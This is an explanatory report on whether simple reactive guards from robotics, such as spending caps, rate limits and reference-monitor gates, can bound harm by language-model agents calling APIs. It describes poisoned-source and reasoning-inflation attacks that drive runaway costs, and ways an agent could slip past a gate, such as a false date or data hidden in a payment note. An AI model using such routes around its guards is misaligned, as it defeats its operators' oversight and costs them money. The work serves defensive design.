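# Whether simple reactive guards from robotics can limit the harm done by software agents acting through APIs

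## What is a reactive guard, and why does it work on a robot?

A reactive guard is a small mechanism, separate from a machine's main controller, that reads one or a few quantities and blocks or stops the machine's action at a fixed limit. One such guard uses a sensor to stop a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of a staircase, and another uses software to pull a fighter aircraft out of a dive when its pilot has passed out. Each measures how close one kind of accident is and takes over the controls when it is near, but neither plans a route or pursues a task.

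Engineers use such guards because a robot's main controller is often too complicated to verify. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now present the same difficulty. Companies let them send email, move money, edit files and run code through other programs' interfaces, but nobody can predict everything they will do. A spending cap or a list of permitted folders looks like the software counterpart of the stair sensor. Whether it can do the same job depends on why the stair sensor works.

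### A floor robot and a fighter aircraft

The Create 2 is a programmable floor robot that shares its design with the Roomba 600 vacuum cleaner. An outside computer can drive it over a serial cable using commands defined in its interface specification (iRobot, 2015). In Safe mode, the outside program has full control of the robot unless a sensor detects a cliff, a wheel drops, or someone plugs in the charger. In any of these cases, the robot stops all its motors and switches to Passive mode, in which the program can read the sensors but cannot move anything. To drive again, the program has to send a new mode command. The cliff rule works the same way whether the program is a beginner's script or a neural network.

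The same document shows two gaps in the guard. Cliff detection works only when the robot moves forward or turns tightly backward, so it won't stop a robot that is reversing straight towards the stairs. A single command, Full, also switches off the cliff, wheel-drop and charger protections, after which the robot carries out any command, including one that drives it over the edge.

Fighter aircraft carry a much more elaborate guard against a similar accident. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA jointly developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flight into terrain accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in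 May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path enters the buffer, the system takes control. The F-16 version uses the same manoeuvre in every situation, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull, and hands control back once the aircraft will clear the ground. The designers chose a manoeuvre that engineers could verify beforehand and that pilots already knew from training, rather than having the system compute the best escape for each case.

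The engineers also had to decide how late the system should act, since pilots sometimes fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues recount, test pilots dived at the ground from many angles and triggered a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the engineers concluded that an alert pilot would pull up while there were still at least 1.5 seconds left to start a recovery that clears the ground. A takeover that begins later than that therefore doesn't interrupt deliberate low flying. One pilot warned that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

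Its record is good, though the published counts come from the organisations that built it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ because they were made at different times.

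### The stopping sum

A reactive guard can prevent a collision if it triggers while the robot still has room to stop. A floor robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, the top speed that iRobot's interface accepts, travels 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres if the guard takes 0.1 seconds to react. If the robot then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels another v²/2a = 0.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.125 metres, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. (The reaction time and deceleration are round numbers for illustration.) The total is 0.175 metres, so a guard that triggers more than 0.175 metres from a wall will prevent the collision.

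The stopping distance doesn't depend on the planner. The robot still stops in 0.175 metres if the planner has a wrong map or a bad goal, or if an attacker has taken it over. The distance does depend on the robot's speed and braking. If the floor is wet and the brakes manage only half the assumed deceleration, the distance grows to 0.30 metres and a guard set at 0.175 fails. If someone fits faster motors and doubles the speed, the distance on a dry floor rises to 0.6 metres. An engineer can measure all of these quantities in an afternoon, but can't measure the planner's intentions so easily.

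Hobbs and colleagues generalize the braking part of this calculation. They separate the states in which no accident has happened yet from the smaller set of states in which the machine can still avoid one. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. A guard has to act at the edge of the smaller set. For a car with a maximum deceleration of one unit, that edge is where the distance to the wall equals half the square of the speed.

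### Brooks's layers and the Simplex architecture

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that most researchers in the mid-1980s divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. Sensor data went into a model of the world, a planner used the model to make a plan, and the motors carried it out. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed dividing the system by behaviour instead. His bottom layer, level 0, only keeps the robot from touching objects. Level 1 makes it wander, level 2 makes it explore, and the higher levels on his list build maps and make plans. Brooks built and debugged level 0 first and then never altered it.

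Inside level 0, a small module named Collide checks a map of sonar echoes. When something is directly ahead, Collide sends a halt signal to the module that drives the robot forward. It sends the signal whether or not the robot is moving, and the signal has no effect if the robot is stationary. Brooks reported no collisions over several hours of running, but noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

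However, Brooks let higher layers suppress signals in lower ones, and his level 1 replaces level 0's command to flee from an obstacle. The halt line remains in the wiring diagrams of the later levels, but no rule in the architecture protects it.

Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, written under the computer scientist Lui Sha, traces the Simplex architecture to Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes the original design, in which an unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine. A decision module switches to a simple baseline controller when the advanced controller is about to cause a safety violation. Engineers have to verify only the baseline controller and the decision module. The module cannot wait until the next state is unsafe, because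 a moving machine has inertia and by then it may be too late.

Mehmood and colleagues go further and do not require a verified baseline controller. Their decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has checked will keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as "steer to the side of the road and stop". It replaces this sequence only with another that passes the same check. If the machine starts with a safe sequence, then by induction it has one at every later step, so it stays safe whatever either controller outputs. The proof assumes that the decision module is correct and the model of the machine is accurate. As the paper points out, a module that rejects every new command is also perfectly safe, so a useful guard must also let a competent controller work.

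Roboticists still build on the design. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path on a narrow sidewalk. A learned controller steers the robot. When the robot is about to leave the region from which a conventional controller can recover, the conventional controller takes over. It keeps control for a minimum period so that the two do not switch back and forth and destabilise the robot.

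### Five conditions

These cases share features that suggest what a reactive guard needs. The list below is this report's own, not a robotics standard.

The hazard must show up in a quantity that the system can easily measure or compute. For the floor robot, this is the cliff sensor's reading. The aircraft's system has to do more work, predicting a path and comparing it with a map, but it still produces a single number, the time left in which a recovery would succeed. A guard cannot protect against a hazard that its quantity does not register, as when the robot reverses straight towards the stairs.

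Every route to harm must pass one gate. A floor robot can drive itself off a step only by turning its wheels, and whoever controls the motors controls that accident completely. The guard needs no list of the bad plans that might lead to the stairs, because all of them end in the same motor command. (Robots can also do harm with quite ordinary motions, which a distance sensor would pass.)

A guard needs time to act, and the stopping sum gives the amount. The guard must fire early enough to prevent the accident, but not so early that it gets in the way and its users disable it.

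A guard that works by stopping the robot needs stopping to be safe. For a ground vehicle it usually is, and the vehicle can stay at rest indefinitely. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers had to supply another action that is safe to take without further thought. But the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could itself cause an accident. Its designers ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions.

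Finally, the controller must not be able to alter what the guard reads. The cliff sensor measures the floor directly and takes no input from the planner. Auto GCAS also checks its own inputs, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An off switch within the controller's reach undermines the guard more than a false reading does, and iRobot's Full command is such a switch. F-16 pilots can also switch off Auto GCAS, which helped win their trust. This does little harm, because pilots want to avoid the crashes that the guard prevents, and an unconscious pilot cannot use the switch. An off switch is riskier when the controller might use it to reach a goal.

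### From motors to API calls

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and carries out the tool calls it writes. A tool call is a structured piece of output that names an operation and gives its details, such as "pay 40 dollars to account 1187". The program passes the call to an application programming interface (API), which is the fixed set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another. In this example, a bank's API makes the payment and returns a receipt, the program adds the receipt to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. An agent may make hundreds of such calls in one task.

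A guard for this arrangement belongs at an enforcement point, a place outside the agent where a check runs on every call before it takes effect. This might be a small server between the agent and the bank. Only the server holds the bank password, so the agent cannot make a payment that the server rejects.

*Bridging Intelligence and Instinct* (Zhang and Lu, 2023) proposes something close to this for a robot. A language model issues commands, often as API calls, to a separate "instinct" layer, which checks each one and may refuse it. The layer also handles obstacle avoidance on dedicated low-latency hardware and keeps working when the language model fails. Because the commands end in motor movements, the layer can still judge them by physical distances and loads, which a guard on a payment service or mail server cannot measure.

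The amount of a payment is as easy to read as a sonar echo, and an API call has no inertia, so the enforcement point can hold it for as long as the check takes. Other features of the robot are less certain to carry over. The amount doesn't show whether account 1187 belongs to a supplier or a thief. The agent may have a second way to move the money, perhaps through a program it writes and runs. A refused call may leave a job half done. This leaves open which of the five conditions still hold for API calls.

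## What can a check on API calls enforce in principle?

Computer security engineers faced a similar question in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts that no available system could do this safely. The systems' designers had assumed that violations would be accidental, so their controls caught mistakes but could not withstand a user who wrote a program to get around them. Every known attempt by a team of friendly attackers to break in had succeeded. Anderson added that even a failed attempt would prove little, because the team might have missed a flaw.

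A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another resource. Programs must not be able to bypass the monitor, or to alter it or the records it relies on. The monitor must also be small enough for engineers to verify.

The rule that nothing may bypass the monitor is the single-gate condition from robotics, and the rule against tampering covers the requirement for an independent reading. The requirement that the monitor be small matches the simple decision module in the Simplex architecture.

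A check on API calls can meet all three demands. If only the server that runs the check has the bank password, the agent cannot bypass it. If the agent cannot write to that server, it also cannot edit the record of past payments. A program that adds up payments and compares the total with a limit is short enough to read in full. Anderson's panel also warned that security rarely works when it is added to a finished system. For example, an agent that already has its own copy of the password can bypass a guard installed later.

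A monitor that meets the three demands checks every call. But there are some rules that no check of this kind can enforce, however well it is built.

### Safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) derives a limit on what such monitors can enforce. His monitor follows a single run of a program, one step at a time, and halts the program if the next step would break the rule. It has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

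This restricts the rules in three ways. A rule must permit or forbid each run without reference to other runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can make it acceptable, because the program might stop before that step. Every forbidden run must break the rule after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never halt it.

Rules that meet these restrictions are called safety properties. Write P for the set of permitted runs, σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i steps. P is a safety property if, for every run σ that is not in P, there is a number i such that

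σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

Schneider proved that no monitor of this kind can enforce a rule that is not a safety property. A rule is a safety property if every violation of it has a finite beginning that no later behaviour can repair. The term is technical and has little to do with danger. "Never send an email on a Sunday" is a safety property, while "answer every emergency call eventually" is not.

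One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor into the second state, where any attempt to send a message halts the program.

A rule that requires something to happen is harder for a monitor to enforce. Schneider describes a monitor that, once a customer has paid for a service, stops the seller from doing anything except provide it. The seller can still comply by doing nothing. No monitor can guarantee that every paying customer gets the service, because at any moment the seller might still provide it later.

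Schneider's later lecture slides, *Science of Security*, give further examples of what a monitor can and cannot enforce. It can ensure that only Alice reads a certain file, or that a server handles requests in the order they arrive. It cannot ensure that one value is uncorrelated with another, because that depends on comparing runs.

A monitor can still enforce some rules that cannot be enforced by inspecting a program before it runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compare the two approaches in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. Their example is a rule that a program must never write to a disk's boot sector, which a computer reads when it starts. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do this, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. A monitor can enforce the rule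 by letting the program run and intervening only when the next operation is a write to the boot sector. Similarly, a check on API calls can refuse a payment that would exceed a budget without predicting whether the language model will ever attempt one.

However, a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is obvious as soon as the time runs out. But the monitor cannot prevent the violation, because time keeps passing after it halts the program.

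*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the steps that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure. It cannot prevent the failure, but it can prevent any login that would break the rule. It cannot enforce a rule that every request leads to a delivery within three time units, because that rule is broken by the passing of time, which the monitor cannot prevent.

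Basin and colleagues also proved that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. The rule must permit the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet. An algorithm must be able to determine whether the run so far is the beginning of a permitted one. Every violation must become irreparable at a step that the monitor can prevent.

An enforcement point for API calls likewise observes many events that it cannot refuse, such as time passing, emails arriving and users changing their minds. It can refuse only the agent's next call. It can therefore enforce "send nothing after the user withdraws permission", but not "pay the rent by the first of the month", because it cannot stop the deadline from passing.

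### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to language-model agents. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money on behalf of a user, under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one payee in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

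Ray calls the check at the enforcement point a gate. Before a call takes effect, the gate can allow it, block it or replace it with another call. It decides based on the proposed call, the earlier calls that took effect, and the answers to certain yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can propose something else, whereas Schneider's monitor would halt the agent.

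A good gate is sound and transparent. It is sound if it lets no violation through, whatever sequence of calls the agent proposes, and transparent if it never blocks or changes a call in a run that obeys the rule. A gate that blocks every call, for example, is sound but not transparent.

By Ray's Theorem 1, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has the kind of memory needed to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. In Ray's model, this memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers that store data such as a name, and counters, including a separate one for each payee. The theorem excludes rules that no run satisfies and assumes that the answers to the yes-or-no questions are always correct.

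Ray proves that these conditions are sufficient by constructing the gate. It tracks the history and blocks exactly the calls that would make it unacceptable. A blocked call has no effect, so the history stays acceptable after every step. If the agent's run obeys the rule, the gate blocks nothing.

The conditions are also necessary. If a rule is not a safety property, it forbids some run whose every finite beginning could still be continued into a permitted run. Suppose the agent proposes the calls of this run one by one. A transparent gate must not disturb a permitted run, and at each step the agent might be partway through one, so the gate has to allow every call and the whole forbidden run takes effect. Ray shows that the same argument applies to a gate that chooses at random or replaces calls. The gate also cannot enforce some rules that a system could enforce by delaying or undoing payments.

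The revocation rule needs memory only for a flag that changes when the user revokes access. A rule that a person must log in before opening a file needs a flag and one register for the name of the person who logged in. The payment rule needs counters.

### Running the counter by hand

Take a cap of $500 per payee per day. For each payee, the gate stores s, the amount it has already allowed today. When the assistant proposes a transfer of v dollars, the gate blocks it if s + v > 500. Otherwise, it allows the transfer and adds v to s. Here is what happens when the assistant proposes four transfers to the same payee:

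| Proposed transfer | Already sent | Total if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | Allowed |
| $250 | $200 | $450 | Allowed |
| $100 | $450 | $550 | Blocked |
| $50 | $450 | $500 | Allowed |

The blocked transfer leaves the counter at $450, because the gate counts only payments that go through, so a later transfer of $50 still passes. The assistant cannot send this payee more than $500 in a day by splitting or reordering its transfers. This holds even if an attacker has taken over the assistant, just as a robot's stopping distance doesn't depend on its planner.

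But the cap applies to each payee separately. If the assistant sends $500 to each of twenty payees, every transfer passes and $10,000 leaves the account. The gate applies its rule correctly, but the rule doesn't limit the total. To limit it, the user needs a global counter that adds up transfers to all payees. With a global cap of $2,000, the gate allows the first four payments of $500 and blocks the fifth, which would bring the total to $2,500.

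The user can add a global cap without redesigning the per-payee cap. Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all of their rules, because a step goes ahead only if every monitor accepts it.

The daily limit also needs a way to tell one day from the next. In Ray's design, a trusted clock attaches the date to each transfer, and the gate keeps a separate counter for each combination of payee and date. The gate never has to reset a counter, because the first transfer to a payee on a new day starts a new counter at zero. A rate limit works the same way, except that each call adds one to the counter. Under a limit of 100 calls per hour, the gate blocks the 101st call stamped with the same hour.

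If the assistant could supply the date, it could get another $500 allowance by giving tomorrow's date. Even with an accurate clock, a payee can receive $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Ray's counters accept only non-negative amounts. Otherwise, a "transfer" of minus $300 would lower the counter and allow more payments.

### Why it helps that the counters only rise

Caps, quotas and rate limits all use counters that never go down, which makes them easier to check for mistakes. A company that writes dozens of rules for its agents would want to find the mistakes before the agents start work. One basic test is whether a rule can ever block anything. If it can't, it probably contains a mistake, and the company has less protection than it thinks.

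Ray proves that an algorithm can always answer this question for a class of rules that includes ordinary caps, quotas and rate limits. The proof depends on two simplifications. The earlier counter with a limit of 500 can never come back down once it passes 500, so the algorithm can treat all larger values as a single case. If amounts are in whole dollars, this leaves 502 cases, the values from 0 to 500 and "over 500".

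The second simplification is that the algorithm needs to examine only one payee, even though there might be thousands. Each payee's counter changes only when that payee receives money, so a run that breaks the cap for one payee will still break it after the algorithm deletes all the transfers to everyone else.

Rules that contain several counters with large limits can still produce a huge number of combinations. But the algorithm can search through them using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, so the problem is in the complexity class PSPACE. Running the gate takes much less computation than analysing it. For each transfer, the gate looks up the payee's counter, does one addition and compares the result with the cap.

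If counters can go down as well as up, and a rule can test whether a counter is zero, two counters are enough to carry out any computation. This is a classic result about Minsky machines, simple computers whose programs only add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or check whether it is zero. Ray constructs a set of rules that simulates such a machine and reaches a forbidden state only if the machine halts. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every set of rules of this kind, whether the rules ever block a call, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

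The gate can still enforce these rules, even though the company can no longer rely on software to find every rule that never fires. When each call arrives, the gate only has to update the counters and check whether the next step is forbidden, just as a monitor can protect the boot sector without predicting what a program will do.

Even simple rules can fall outside the class that Ray's algorithm covers. A cap that gives credit for refunds, for example, needs a counter that can fall. The algorithm's guarantee then no longer applies, although one falling counter does not by itself make the analysis impossible, since the impossibility proof uses two. Comparing counters creates the same problem, even if they only rise. A rule that payments to Alice must never exceed payments to Bob depends on the difference between two counters, which can fall.

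These are mathematical results, and Ray did not test them on working agents. Ray acknowledges that many of the ingredients are classical, including the undecidability of two-counter machines. A script checks the simplified counters against the full ones for caps up to three and runs of up to five calls, but Ray describes this as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

### Unenforceable and unsensed rules

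The remaining rule, against emailing personal data to people who are not on the approved list, is a safety property. The assistant breaks it at the moment a forbidden email goes out, and nothing it does later can undo that. The gate can also block the email beforehand. If each email came with a reliable label showing whether it contained personal data, Theorem 1 would give a perfect gate, even simpler than the one for payments because it wouldn't need a counter.

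Nobody has a reliable way to compute the answer from the call. The gate can compare the recipient's address with the approved list, and it can search the text for a number formatted like a credit card number. But an email saying that the tenant in flat 4 has stopped taking her medication has no such format, and whether it identifies someone may depend on what the recipient already knows. Ray therefore uses a judge, a fallible classifier, to estimate the answer. The guarantee of Theorem 1 then no longer holds, and the user has to accept some combination of misses and false blocks.

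A rule is *unenforceable* if no gate could enforce it even with perfect information about every call so far, as with "Pay the rent by the first of the month." A rule is *unsensed* if a gate could enforce it with the right information, but the enforcement point can't reliably get that information, as with the personal-data rule.

Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons an enforcement mechanism may fail, a distinction they say people often overlook. It may lack the computing power to use the information it has, in which case a more powerful mechanism might succeed. Or it may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case any other mechanism with access to the same events will also fail. A payment to a thief's account is a clear example of missing information, since no amount of computing on the call will reveal who owns the account. Personal data is a mixed case, because the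 gate has the full text of the email but may lack some of the facts that make the data personal.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A gate could not enforce the rent rule even with more information, but another program could pay the rent or warn the user when the deadline is near. More information would help with personal data. For instance, a company could label the records in its database before the assistant reads them, and a trusted program could keep the labels attached to any text copied from those records. The gate would then read the labels instead of interpreting the text.

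Another remedy is to replace the rule the gate cannot check with a stricter one that it can. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that follows from it. For example, a gate could block all emails to people who are not on an approved list. The assistant could not then email personal data to a stranger, but it also could not answer a harmless question from a new customer. Similarly, Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file can prevent a program from leaking the contents of files, but it also blocks unrelated messages.

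Even a strict rule protects only against the actions it covers. Schneider warns that the ban on sending works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. An assistant's payment tool might be one such way. If the bank lets customers attach a note to a transfer, the assistant could send a stranger one cent with the tenant's medical details in the note, and the payment counter would rise by only one cent.

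## How well do spending caps, rate limits and quotas bound losses?

The payment gate described earlier can add up transfers exactly, because the agent has to state each amount in advance. An agent's running costs are harder to cap. Companies usually pay the provider of the agent's language model by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. Nobody knows how many tokens a reply will contain until the model finishes it, and by then the company owes the money.

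### Reserving money before each call

Hotels have a similar problem with guests who might empty the minibar. At check-in, the hotel blocks an amount on the guest's card that should cover any likely bill, and at checkout it replaces the block with the actual charge. A guard can treat API calls the same way. It keeps two figures, the money S that the agent has spent on finished calls and the money R that the guard has reserved for calls still in progress. When the agent proposes a call, the guard works out a quote q, the most that the call could cost. With a cap of B, it admits the call only if

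S + R + q ≤ B.

It then adds q to R. When the call finishes at an actual cost of c, the guard subtracts q from R and adds c to S.

Suppose the cap is $10, the agent has spent $8, and the guard has reserved $1.20 for a call in progress. The agent proposes another call with a quote of $0.90. The sum is $8 + $1.20 + $0.90 = $10.10, so the guard refuses. A guard that ignored the reservation would compare $8.90 with the cap and admit the call, and the two calls could then take the total to $10.10. The first call then finishes and costs only $0.70, so the agent has spent $8.70 and the guard has nothing reserved. If the agent proposes the $0.90 call again, the sum is $9.60 and the guard admits it.

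The total stays within the cap as long as no call costs more than its quote. S + R starts at zero. Admitting a call adds its quote q to S + R, and the guard admits the call only if the result is at most B. When the call finishes, S + R changes by c − q, which is never positive because the cost c is at most q. S + R therefore never exceeds B, and neither does S. This holds whatever the agent's goals are and however many calls it makes at once.

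*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to cap tokens. To quote a call, its guard counts the tokens in the complete request, including the conversation so far and the descriptions of the agent's tools. It then adds a small margin and the longest reply the provider will let the model write. Multiplying these token counts by the provider's prices would give a quote in dollars. For example, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request of 20,000 tokens with a reply limit of 1,000 is quoted at $0.05 + $0.01 = $0.06. If the model writes only 200 tokens, the call costs $0.052.

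In Chen and colleagues' design, if the connection fails after the guard has sent a request, the guard keeps the reservation until it can establish what happened, since the provider may still charge for the call. If a receipt shows a cost above the quote, the guard stops the run, and they do not claim that their bound holds for that run.

### Rate limits and the accounting agent

A rate limit counts calls, so it needs no quotes. One common design is the token bucket, in which the "tokens" are permits and have nothing to do with pieces of text. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits a second until it is full. Each call uses up one permit, and when the bucket is empty the guard refuses the call or makes it wait. In any period of t seconds, the bucket starts with at most b permits and gains at most rt, so the number of calls is at most

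b + rt.

A rate limit of 10 calls a second, plus a burst of 20, allows an agent at most 620 calls in a minute and 36,020 in an hour.

Whether that limit is useful depends on what each call costs. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case study from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent fell into a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

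That works out at about $3.33 a call. A $500 cap would have stopped the agent after 150 calls, or about 36 seconds at its average pace. A limit of 10 calls a second might never have triggered, because the agent averaged only a little over four. That limit would have let it spend up to about $120,000 an hour. A limit of one call every ten seconds would have kept the hourly cost to about $1,200, but would also have slowed the agent's ordinary work.

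A rate limit is like the maximum speed in the robot's stopping-distance calculation. It limits how much the agent can spend while someone reacts, but something else has to stop the agent. If the limit allows a burst of b calls plus r calls per second, each call costs at most p dollars, and a person shuts the agent down after T seconds, the loss is at most (b + rT)p. T may be long at night or on weekends.

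The price of a call can also rise during a run. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common security risks. If an agent reprocesses its whole conversation at every turn, the first turn may cost about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50. A hundred turns would cost 10 cents at the first price, but about $25 if the price climbs steadily, even though no single request looks excessive.

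OWASP calls this kind of risk unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth place in its 2025 list to sixth in 2026. The security company Forcepoint simulated one version, in which a research assistant reads a poisoned source that keeps suggesting related topics to look up. Without a call budget, the assistant made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics, and a "circuit breaker" that stops a run when tasks multiply too fast, it made one call and spent $0.02. Forcepoint chose the 500-call ceiling and the price of two cents per call for the demonstration, so the result doesn't show how large such losses would be. It also doesn't show whether the guarded assistant could still finish its research. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this attack in the real world.

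### Sixty-three overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected reports about overruns from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Khan chose 21 open-source agent projects, each of which either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs, and searched their reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates, including 63 in which users described an actual overrun. Most of the other 47 were requests for a budget control or admissions by a project's maintainers that it lacked one.

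Khan looked for projects that had this problem, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across many projects but not how common they are. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without using the budget keywords and found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person did the classifying.

Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026), which surveyed people who manage technology spending, reports that 97 percent of organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and that 32 percent had automatic breakers for agents stuck in a loop. But almost any session that costs more than planned would count towards the 97 percent, so the 36 percent that reported a material effect on their budget or operations is a more informative figure. Cognizant also sells AI services to companies like those it surveyed.

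Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that the software failed to show properly, and 13 involved requests that kept growing as the agent added material to them. In 12, the framework had no overall budget control, and in 11 an agent overspent by handing work to several sub-agents. A second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with this grouping, so the counts are rough. Most of the losses were modest. The largest was about $2,150, and one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days.

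Many frameworks limit the number of steps an agent may take rather than the money it spends. Khan reproduced one of the retry loops and ran it with a cap of two cents under five existing limits. Three limited steps or turns, and two tracked money but checked the total only after each call. All five let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 runs. Khan's own guard, which reserves money before each call, kept spending within the cap every time. The model's settings made its output nearly identical from run to run, so 30 runs are not much stronger evidence than one. Khan then ran 160 more with varying randomness and again found no overshoot with the reserving guard. In a related test with a smaller cap, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap.

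The reserving guard can be simple. With only one agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as Khan's library, and so did Agent Contracts, another tool that can refuse a call before sending it. The important difference from the two money trackers is when the guard checks. A guard that counts only past spending will allow a $3.33 call when the agent has spent $9.99 of a $10 cap, bringing the total to $13.32. With a $500 cap, one extra call would hardly matter. The overshoot grows when calls run in parallel, since n calls that start just below the cap can together exceed it by up to n times the price of the most expensive call.

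### Sub-agents that share a budget

An agent often divides a job among several sub-agents that work at the same time and share one budget. Khan tested this with three sub-agents and a cap of 60 thousandths of a cent. The guard estimated that each call would cost 31 thousandths, but each actually cost 23.

In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked while recorded spending was zero, saw that 31 was below 60, and went ahead. They spent 69, and the same thing happened in all 30 runs. Each check was correct at the time, but the spending figure it used was out of date by the time the calls finished.

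The remedy is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. The first sub-agent reserved 31. A second reservation would have brought the total to 62, so the guard refused the other sub-agents. Spending ended at 23, and none of 30 runs exceeded the cap. Dividing the budget in advance also works if each share covers the estimate. Khan's first attempt gave each sub-agent 20, which was too little, so the guard refused all three. With a cap of 100 and 33 for each, all three finished their calls and spent 69 in total.

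Khan's library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that gives the same budget to two sub-agents, so the programmer learns of the mistake before the program runs. In Python, the programmer has to remember to use the lock.

### Costs above the quote

The proof fails when a call costs more than its quote. Some models generate long hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and providers charge for it. According to Khan, the usual limit on reply length does not cover this reasoning in several model families, including OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1. First attempts to allow for it were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. For such models, Khan recommends the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit, with reservation as a second layer. In the SC Media article, Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh describes how an attacker can exploit the gap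 by adding an instruction to an ordinary question that tells the model to examine its own reasoning from every possible angle.

Quotes can also be too low because a guard that estimates tokens from the length of the text can undercount them. In Khan's tests on Anthropic's models, the worst undercount was by a factor of 1.88, for requests with nested tool descriptions, so Khan doubles the estimate. A provider might also raise its prices during a run.

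A spending cap can still limit losses when a call costs more than its quote, because the guard records the actual cost afterwards. If the agent makes one call at a time, the total can exceed the cap by at most the difference between the last call's cost and its quote. For example, if the agent has spent $9 of a $10 cap and a call quoted at $1 costs $4, the total is $13 and the guard refuses all further calls.

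Missing records are more dangerous, because a guard that treats them as zero cost lets the agent repeat a call indefinitely without raising the counter. Khan points to bug reports in which the provider's usage figures were incomplete, and an agent that cancels a reply halfway may never receive the final figure. A guard can avoid undercounting by charging the full quote whenever the final figure is missing.

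### Alerts, rising ceilings and stolen keys

Cloud companies offer budget alerts, which send a message when spending passes a threshold but don't stop the calls. Multiplayer.it's *Google Cloud* describes how Jesse Davies, the founder of Agentic Labs, ran up a Google bill of A$25,672.86 overnight with an alert set at A$10. An attacker had found an old web service of his that was still public and sent more than 60,000 requests through it. Davies's account also had a spending ceiling of 2,000 dollars, but when his bill passed 1,000 dollars, Google's system automatically moved him to a higher tier without telling him and raised the ceiling to between 20,000 and 100,000 dollars.

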